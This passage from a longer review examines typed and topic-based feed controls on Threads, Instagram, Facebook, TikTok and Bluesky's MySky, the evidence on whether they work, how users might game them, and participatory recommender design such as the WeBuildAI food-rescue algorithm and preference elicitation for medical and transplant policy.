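Threads, Meta's text-based social network, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and Threads adjusts that user's feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Threads added a private version in June, as Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) reported.

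| Control | Introduced | What users can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | 2024 | More or less of broad topics such as sports or dance, using sliders |
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | December 2025 | More or less of any topic they type in |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | February 2026 | More or less of something for three days, in a public post |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | June 2026 | The same in private, for one, three or seven days |
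| Facebook, new controls | October 2026 | Topics to add or remove, and requests in their own words |

TikTok added keyword filters in 2025 that also catch related words, so someone who filters out "remodeling" will see less about "renovation" too.

Instagram's control began with Reels, its short videos, and expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* says that users can see and change an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations. Posts that appear because of one of these topics carry a label such as "From Running".

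Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technology in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Language models can now describe in words a cluster of posts that a ranking system has placed close together. The platform can use these descriptions to show people what it has inferred about them, and people can correct it in words.

Seeing the list of topics may be as useful as editing it. The sports fans who chose a beard-cutting video to get more sport were guessing at how TikTok groups its content. Someone who can see that "sport" is missing from their topics can just add it.

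With the controls Facebook announced on October 13, 2026, the company may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked, and let them answer in their own words, according to its explanation in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). The cat-lover could press "Interested" and explain that she likes cat videos but doesn't want a feed full of them, which she couldn't express with a like alone.

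Some tools go further and let people build their own feeds. In *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, Perez reports that Attie, an app from the social network Bluesky, creates custom feeds from typed commands.

### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. If the person asks for fewer medical videos and then watches one to the end, it is unclear whether they have changed their mind.

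Trattner reports that Meta combines Facebook users' instructions with its existing signals. When Dear Algo launched, Meta didn't disclose how much weight requests would get, how it would handle conflicting ones, or what would happen after a request's three days ended, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. The head of Threads has said that engaging with the requested posts also teaches the main algorithm, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. A three-day request for basketball could therefore affect the feed for longer if the user engages with many of the posts.

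The effect of a request depends heavily on how much weight the platform gives it. In an invented example, a platform estimates interest in a topic by the share of its videos that a user finishes, and recommends the topic freely if the estimate is above 50%. Trattner's worried friend has finished 40 of 50 medical videos, so the estimate is 80%. The platform counts a request for fewer as 50 skipped videos, which lowers the estimate to 40/100, or 40%. A few medical videos still get through. If the user finishes the next 20, the estimate rises to 60/120, or 50%, and after one more the platform recommends the topic freely again.

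If the platform instead follows the request strictly for three days and then drops it, the user sees no medical videos during that time. On the fourth day the estimate is 80% again, because the record hasn't changed.

The "relapses" in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit raised the same doubt. A user who returns to a topic may have changed their mind or may be watching on impulse, and viewing time doesn't show which.

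Trattner would let the user decide. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to later behaviour. This also means the platform doesn't have to guess.

How well a strict instruction works depends on how accurately the platform's software sorts posts into topics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate videos are about disasters, and the software recognises 90% of them but mislabels 2% of the other videos as disaster videos. If a user excludes disasters, the platform removes 45 disaster videos and 19 unrelated ones, and misses five disaster videos. Trattner notes that TikTok itself says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject. He suggests that platforms show users how they interpreted a request and let users correct the interpretation.

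European law only partly covers direct user control. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and the ways users can influence them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

### How much do controls change?

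The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's older controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

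Liu and colleagues' later audit found a much larger effect for "Not interested". But their automated accounts had watched only one topic and pressed the button many times, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had varied histories and rejected videos as they came across them. The button may work well for someone who uses it persistently on one subject and poorly for someone who uses it occasionally.

There is much less evidence on the newer controls. Meta's announcement of Dear Algo and Instagram's announcement of Your Algorithm give no figures on how much feeds change or whether users are happier with them. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried Instagram's control was surprised by how quickly it seemed to adjust, but the control also labelled a skiing clip as "snowboarding" and offered no way to ask for fewer ads. *Compass* is still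 the most encouraging trial, but its designers built the system to follow users' reflections, so we can't infer from the result how a commercial platform would treat a similar request.

Trattner proposes testing whether corrections last by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Kaplan and colleagues' copying method would suit this. One account could type a request to see less of a topic but keep watching it, a second could type the same request and skip the topic, and a third could keep watching without making a request. Comparing the first and third would show how much the request changes recommendations when behaviour contradicts it.

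Even a control that works perfectly helps only the people who use it. Social Media Today doubted that people would use Instagram's, though it had no data. The evidence on YouTube's and Kuaishou's older buttons supports some scepticism. Typing a sentence may be easier than finding the right menu, but people still have to know they can do it and think it's worth the trouble.

### Wishes that people haven't formed yet

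Typed instructions also depend on people knowing what they want. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often don't. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a size and a budget, but can't say how deep the tread should be if they have never thought about it.

A distinction from economics divides product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge an "experience" feature, such as slow-building tension in a film. For a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation.

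To check this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person answered questions about ten features and could ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so some people may have made one up to have an answer.

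The researchers then tested five language models on simulated shoppers, using catalogues of clothes, films and books. Each shopper had one target item but was initially aware of only a few of their own preferences, on average fewer than two of about 88 in the film test. The model had five turns of conversation to ask questions, show examples and explain features before recommending five items. The shopper then picked one based on the preferences they had formed by that point.

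Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start. After a conversation with a shopper who didn't yet know their own preferences, the two chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% with these conversations in any of the three catalogues. The models could search well enough, but they often failed to teach shoppers what they needed to know, or described the items too poorly for shoppers to recognise the right one.

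This is a harder test than most feeds face. A feed doesn't have to find one particular film among more than 26,000, and a viewer loses little by getting a good film instead of the ideal one. Feeds also constantly show people examples. Facebook's follow-up questions use these by asking what someone disliked while the post is still in front of them. An empty box that asks what the user would like to see is more likely to get a vague answer.

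Other wishes are clear but aspirational. Someone asks for documentaries, gets them, and skips them all. Perhaps they only liked the idea, or perhaps they still want to watch documentaries but were too tired that evening. The gaps that Kim and colleagues found in young people's news choices suggest this is common. When a request has an end date, the platform can naturally ask at that point whether the change was an improvement. Meta's announcement of Dear Algo mentions no such question.

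### Can people game their instructions?

A typed request costs almost nothing to exaggerate, and a platform that only partly follows requests gives people a reason to do so.

Suppose a user wants 30% of their feed to be news, but their past behaviour suggests 10%. If the platform averages their request with that 10%, asking for 30% gets them 20%, and they have to ask for 50% to get 30%. The platform then has a false record of how much news they want, and if it later follows requests exactly, it will show them too much. If it had followed requests exactly from the start, the user would have had no reason to exaggerate.

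Most controls accept only "more" or "less", so people would exaggerate in other ways, such as repeating a request or asking for no politics at all when they want a little. The mean created the same problem in the forum example, except that here the user is competing with their own past behaviour instead of with other members. A platform that wants honest instructions should therefore make their effect clear and predictable, even if it sometimes thinks it knows better.

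People also have reasons to misstate what they want when others can see their requests. Someone might ask for poetry in a public "Dear Algo" post but not mention wanting celebrity gossip. Other users can't see requests made in the private version.

Reposting requests could help organised groups. A singer's fans could spread a request for more of her songs, and each repost would change only the feed of the person who reposted it. That is more considerate than adding a song to playlists so that an algorithm will recommend it to strangers. But if the fans then like and share what they see, collaborative filtering could still change other people's feeds. The requests themselves could also influence strangers' recommendations, depending on what else Meta does with them.

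### What control over topics leaves unchanged

A user who chooses the topics doesn't necessarily choose how the platform picks posts within them. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a final stage that ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for instance by liking or saving. Someone who asks for more local politics could get the angriest posts about it, because those attract the most reactions. Trattner points out that source, subject and style of coverage are different things, and a reader may want fewer unsolicited disaster videos while still following a local newspaper.

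Platforms also have commercial reasons to offer these controls. Mosseri wrote that giving people this power is in Instagram's "best interest as a business", and Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way to increase engagement. The controls can still be useful, since a better feed can benefit both users and platforms. But these motives suggest that companies will be slower to offer controls that reduce the time people spend on the platform or the number of ads they see.

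MySky, a feed that anyone with a Bluesky account can use, gives people more control over the ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces it as a project by Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed's settings panel shows the whole ranking process as it runs.

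The feed can draw on people the user follows, posts those people liked, topics and authors the user has engaged with, and popular posts from elsewhere. It then ranks posts partly by whether they seem constructive (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). An angry post can count as constructive if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement. MySky's designers chose this standard based on their own judgement of what is good for a conversation, and few users would think to type it as an instruction.

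Stray reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* (2026) that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in August 2026. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026), he explains that the project is meant to give everyone at least one algorithm they can use, see and study. MySky's users chose it, though, so they probably care more than most people about how their feeds affect them.

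More personal control doesn't always serve the public, either. In Milli and colleagues' audit, people saw fewer posts from the other political side when tweets were ranked by their stated preferences. Mosseri worries that AI could eventually generate a whole app for each person, leaving people without a common space.

For harms that spread across a platform, the default settings usually matter more than the optional ones. Suppose 5% of users type a request that cuts the hostile posts they see by 80%. If they previously saw as many as everyone else, total exposure falls by 4%. Cutting hostile posts in the default feed by only 10% would reduce exposure by more than twice as much, and it would also reach the people who, as Trattner puts it, "never open the settings".

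## What does it add to involve users in designing the recommender?

Someone who asks Threads for more basketball gets some control over topics, but Meta still decides how to rank the basketball posts and what goals the whole feed should serve. Users can influence those decisions only by helping to design the recommender. Their involvement might also reduce gaming, since people who helped write the rules may have less reason to work around them.

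### From being asked to having a vote

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies usually build recommenders. Designers think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then try it on many more while measuring clicks or purchases. Users' behaviour helps decide which version the company keeps, but users have no say in what the company measures.

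The researchers distinguish four levels of participation. A music service that wants to help people discover new artists could involve listeners in any of these ways:

- **Consultation:** it asks listeners what they think of its plan.
- **Involvement:** listeners contribute to some of the decisions, such as which controls to offer.
- **Participation:** listeners and artists guide the design and can change its agenda. Co-design usually reaches this level.
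- **Co-production:** they have an equal say over the goals and over whether to launch the result.

Ekstrand and colleagues argue for the last two, especially for recommenders that are meant to do social good, because somebody has to decide what "good" means. Designers who decide alone may impose their values on people who don't share them, and they may also lack practical knowledge. In earlier interviews, teachers said search engines often sent them to reading material behind paywalls, and that they wanted to filter texts by reading level and match them to students' interests.

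The argument is strongest for a specialised tool like that one. Ekstrand and colleagues expect participatory recommenders to start small. They admit that even experts find the metrics hard to interpret, and that sharing power can conflict with a company's pursuit of revenue. They hypothesise that people would trust a recommender more if their community had a meaningful say in it.

### A food charity's algorithm

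In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) carried co-design through to a working algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and on busy days each staff member had to place more than 100. About 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives.

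The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (One of the "volunteers" was a couple who took part together.) Over a year, 15 of them completed every individual session:

1. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two made-up recipients, described by factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight the person gave to each factor.
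2. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Thirteen of them went on to answer another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.
3. The researchers tested both models on 50 new choices and showed participants where the models disagreed. Ten people chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

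The way the researchers asked affected the answers. One staff member's scoring rules favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs of recipients she put more weight on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of day-to-day work. She picked the model learned from those choices, although the one based on her rules appealed to her as a way to push herself. As with the young people who wanted one kind of news and read another, it isn't obvious which answer was her real preference.

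Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each had about eight times as many votes as a donor.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made:

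| | Staff's choices | Collectively built algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. But the researchers compared it with busy staff who tended to remember recent recipients, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from participation. An algorithm that picked eligible recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, scoring 32 for inequality. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed to compare their algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone. The results are also simulated, and Lee and colleagues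 had not yet deployed the system.

Participants said in interviews that the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it. One volunteer still trusted the algorithm but lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access.

A model that votes on someone's behalf may also go out of date. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticises such models for capturing only a "snapshot" of people's values. This is a bigger problem for a video app with millions of users than for a charity that can ask 23 people again.

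### Could participants game the votes?

Lee and colleagues consider whether people might use their knowledge of the system to manipulate it. They conclude that this is "virtually impossible", because each model is used in many unpredictable decisions and its link to any one outcome is so indirect.

That argument is too strong, because a food pantry that can't predict next week's donations can still predict which rules would help it. Suppose a pantry serves 150 people, and its representative writes a rule that gives a huge bonus to organisations of about that size. The rule would help the pantry with almost every donation.

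The gain would be small, though. Suppose 100 organisations are eligible for a donation, so first place earns 99 points. Each recipient representative has about 3 of the 100 votes. A representative who moved their own pantry from 50th to first place would add 49 × 3 = 147 points to its score, or 1.5% of the possible 9,900. That could still lift the pantry into the top twelve if the scores were close. Organisations of a similar size would benefit too, and staff could still choose another recipient.

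The risk grows when many people with the same interest act together. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a simpler method, which averages the weights people give each factor. Suppose 70% of a site's users care only about local news and 30% care only about humour. If everyone is honest, the recommender gives news a weight of 0.7 and humour 0.3. Under the paper's assumptions, the minority gets its way in about 26% of disagreements, slightly less than its share of users.

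Now suppose the majority pretends to dislike humour, with each member reporting a weight of −0.43 for it. Together they contribute 0.7 × −0.43 ≈ −0.3 to the average, which cancels out the minority's 0.3. The recommender then follows the majority every time, and the minority can't improve the result by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disagreement whenever this game has a stable outcome in which nobody randomises. They add that using a Borda count, as the food charity's system does, doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

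### Asking questions that allow for mistakes

Asking people to compare options takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer questions. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl et al., 2023) tests one such method on policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get critical-care beds.

The method assumes that a person gives some weight to each feature of a policy, and starts with every possible set of weights. Each answer rules some of them out. The method then picks its next question by asking how good a recommendation it could guarantee after the least helpful answer:

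choose the question that maximises (over the worst answer) the value of the best policy (under the worst remaining weights)

In an invented example with two features, three policies have these scores:

| Policy | Life-years saved | Equal access across ages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the first question, the method would recommend C, which is worth 0.5 whatever the person's weights are. The best first question is whether they prefer A or B. If they prefer A, they must give at least half of their weight to life-years, so A is worth at least 0.55 to them. B is likewise worth at least 0.55 if they prefer it. Asking them to compare either policy with C could leave the guaranteed value at 0.5.

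People sometimes answer inconsistently, so the method allows for some error in each answer. With an allowance of 0.06, an answer of "A" rules out only those weights under which B would be better by more than 0.06. The guaranteed value of A then falls to about 0.52, which is still above C's. With an allowance of 0.12, it falls to 0.48 and the method continues to choose C. A larger allowance protects people from their own mistakes but makes the method learn more slowly.

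Johnston and colleagues tested this on 193 people from Mechanical Turk, using 25 policies and simulated outcomes based on British data. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with three puzzles between the two sets to clear their memory. Each person then compared the two resulting policies. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 preferred the policy from the method's questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. The paper calls this a 21% improvement, meaning the gap of 33 people is 21% of the 155.

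The result is useful for any panel with limited time. But the method is robust only to random mistakes, and a person who wants to mislead it can give consistently misleading answers. A hospital manager with many elderly patients could answer every question as if only those patients' access mattered. The answers would be consistent with each other, and the method would recommend the policy that suited the manager. The people in the experiment had no such motive, because nobody was going to apply their chosen policy to real patients.

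In real decisions, the people with the most knowledge often have the most at stake. The US organ transplant system used pairwise comparisons to help set the weights in its policy for allocating lungs, and is developing a similar policy for hearts. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that small rural hospitals gain from sharing organs over longer distances while urban ones lose, so both have reason to skew their answers. The paper infers this from the incentives and doesn't measure how much anyone skewed their answers. It recommends asking people which outcomes they want and having a computer find the weights that achieve them. Those questions would be easier to answer, but a hospital could still exaggerate how much it cared about the outcomes that favoured it.

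### What have platforms and media tried?

Recent experiments in media and social platforms have mostly given people a say over moderation, law or funding, and rarely over how feeds are ranked.

Blacksky, a community for Black users on the same network as Bluesky, says it learned through its People's Assembly that private posts were one of its members' biggest needs. Bluesky's moderators wouldn't be able to see these posts, so Blacksky would have to moderate them itself. In *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, marisa, writing for the team, offered members three options: automated moderation, a large volunteer moderator programme, or a mix of the two. Members had helped set the agenda, but the post asked for their feedback without promising to follow a vote.

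Blacksky has also used Polis, a tool in which people vote on one another's statements, according to session notes from FediForum (2026). The notes also report a research finding that members of online communities can't always see how governance decisions are made. Bluesky itself has kept tighter control of its rules. Jonathan Bellack argued in June 2025 that the company was open about almost everything except how it set and enforced its rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jonathan Bellack* page.

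Bluesky lets anyone publish a blocklist, and people who subscribe to it stop seeing posts from the accounts on it. Sokoto (2026) describes this as a way for users to delegate moderation to others. The list's creator makes the decisions, and subscribers can only accept them or unsubscribe. Tournesol's volunteers have more say, since their comparisons of videos determine the videos' scores, although the project's researchers chose the rule for combining them.

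Citizens' assemblies bring together a panel of the public, often chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a citizens' forum on media met between June and October 2025. Its 44 recommendations included a social media ban for children up to the age of ten, according to Mehr Demokratie's *making media fit for the future*. The forum presented them to the president of the state parliament, so politicians and then platforms would have to act before any feed changed. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that the decisions of such assemblies are not always binding.

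An assembly can have real power over an algorithm. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a framework for distributing public money, citizens choose the areas in which projects should have an impact and vote on how much each area counts. Their choices become settings in the funding algorithm. A platform could similarly let a panel set the balance between, for example, local news and entertainment.

Researchers have proposed several such arrangements for feeds. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) would have a representative sample of the public score news stories for civic value, and a recommender would use the scores. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as boosting local news. The ballot would be much easier to game than the scoring, because organised groups could vote every day but couldn't choose to join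 a representative sample.

### Does participation reduce gaming?

Participation could make some gaming unnecessary. On a design panel, the horror fan could say that she likes an occasional comedy, instead of hiding it to protect her feed.

People who know the rules should also waste less effort on mistaken folk theories. A sports fan who knew how TikTok grouped its videos wouldn't watch one about beards to get more football. Knowing the rules may also increase trust. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites findings from participatory projects that people are more inclined to trust an AI tool when they understand how and why it uses certain data. A private mode would be more believable if a panel could check whether the platform kept its promises.

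A formal process can also correct an impression of users that a platform has formed from complaints. The food charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member concluded that she had mainly been hearing from the volunteers who minded long drives.

People may not always use participation to seize influence. When participants in the food project divided up the voting power, nearly all gave donors the smallest share or tied them for it, and the donors agreed. But this was a charity whose members shared a goal, and donors gained little from where their food went. Creators on a video platform, whose income depends on its ranking, would probably want more influence.

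Creators, advertisers and political groups can gain more from influencing a participatory process than from ordinary gaming. Skipping a video mainly changes a user's own feed, but persuading a panel to favour long videos changes everyone's, so lobbying is worthwhile for these groups even when it takes a lot of effort. Choosing panel members by lottery helps, because nobody can get extra seats by opening extra accounts, though interest groups can still try to influence the people chosen.

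Volunteers may not represent everyone else, either. The participants in the food project were almost all white. They did not include the people who ate the food, and Lee and colleagues relied on staff at recipient organisations to speak for those people. On a platform, people whose tastes the panel overlooked would have as much reason as before to steer their feeds.

Knowledge of the rules can also make manipulation easier. Listeners in the music-player experiment changed how they used likes after reading what the algorithm tracked, and doctors seem to respond to rules too. In 2018, the US heart transplant system gave higher priority to patients on a certain kind of heart pump. The share of transplant patients who had been on one before their transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to research cited by Anagnostides and colleagues. Some of these patients may have needed the pump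 for medical reasons, but such a large change is hard to explain without the new incentive.

Consulting users without giving them any power over the system may be worse than not consulting them, because they learn how it works and then find they can't change it. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultations without results can cause "participation fatigue". Users who conclude that consultation is useless will go back to skipping and liking strategically, perhaps with a better idea of which signals work.

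Participation probably affects steering and lobbying differently, though most of these arguments treat gaming as one thing. It gives people a new reason to lobby over the shared rules, and whether it reduces steering depends on which rules they choose. Helping to write a platform's mission statement wouldn't stop the cat-lover from skipping cat videos, but she might stop if she persuaded the platform to promise to keep its usual mix and believed the promise. An engineer could make the same change without a panel, so the panel would contribute by identifying the problem and making the promise credible.

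I found no study that measured strategic feedback before and after users helped design a system. Lee and colleagues left the question to future work, and so does *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which proposes a more recent framework for combining stakeholders' preferences. The evidence of increased trust in the food project came from interviews with people who had volunteered their time, and increased trust doesn't show that users gave honest feedback.

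The music player would suit such a test. One group of listeners could help set the rules for its recommendations, a second could only read those rules, and a third could be told nothing. Afterwards, everyone would rate the songs again in a survey that couldn't affect their recommendations. If the first group's likes matched their survey answers better than the second group's did, taking part would have made feedback more honest, beyond the effect of knowing the rules.
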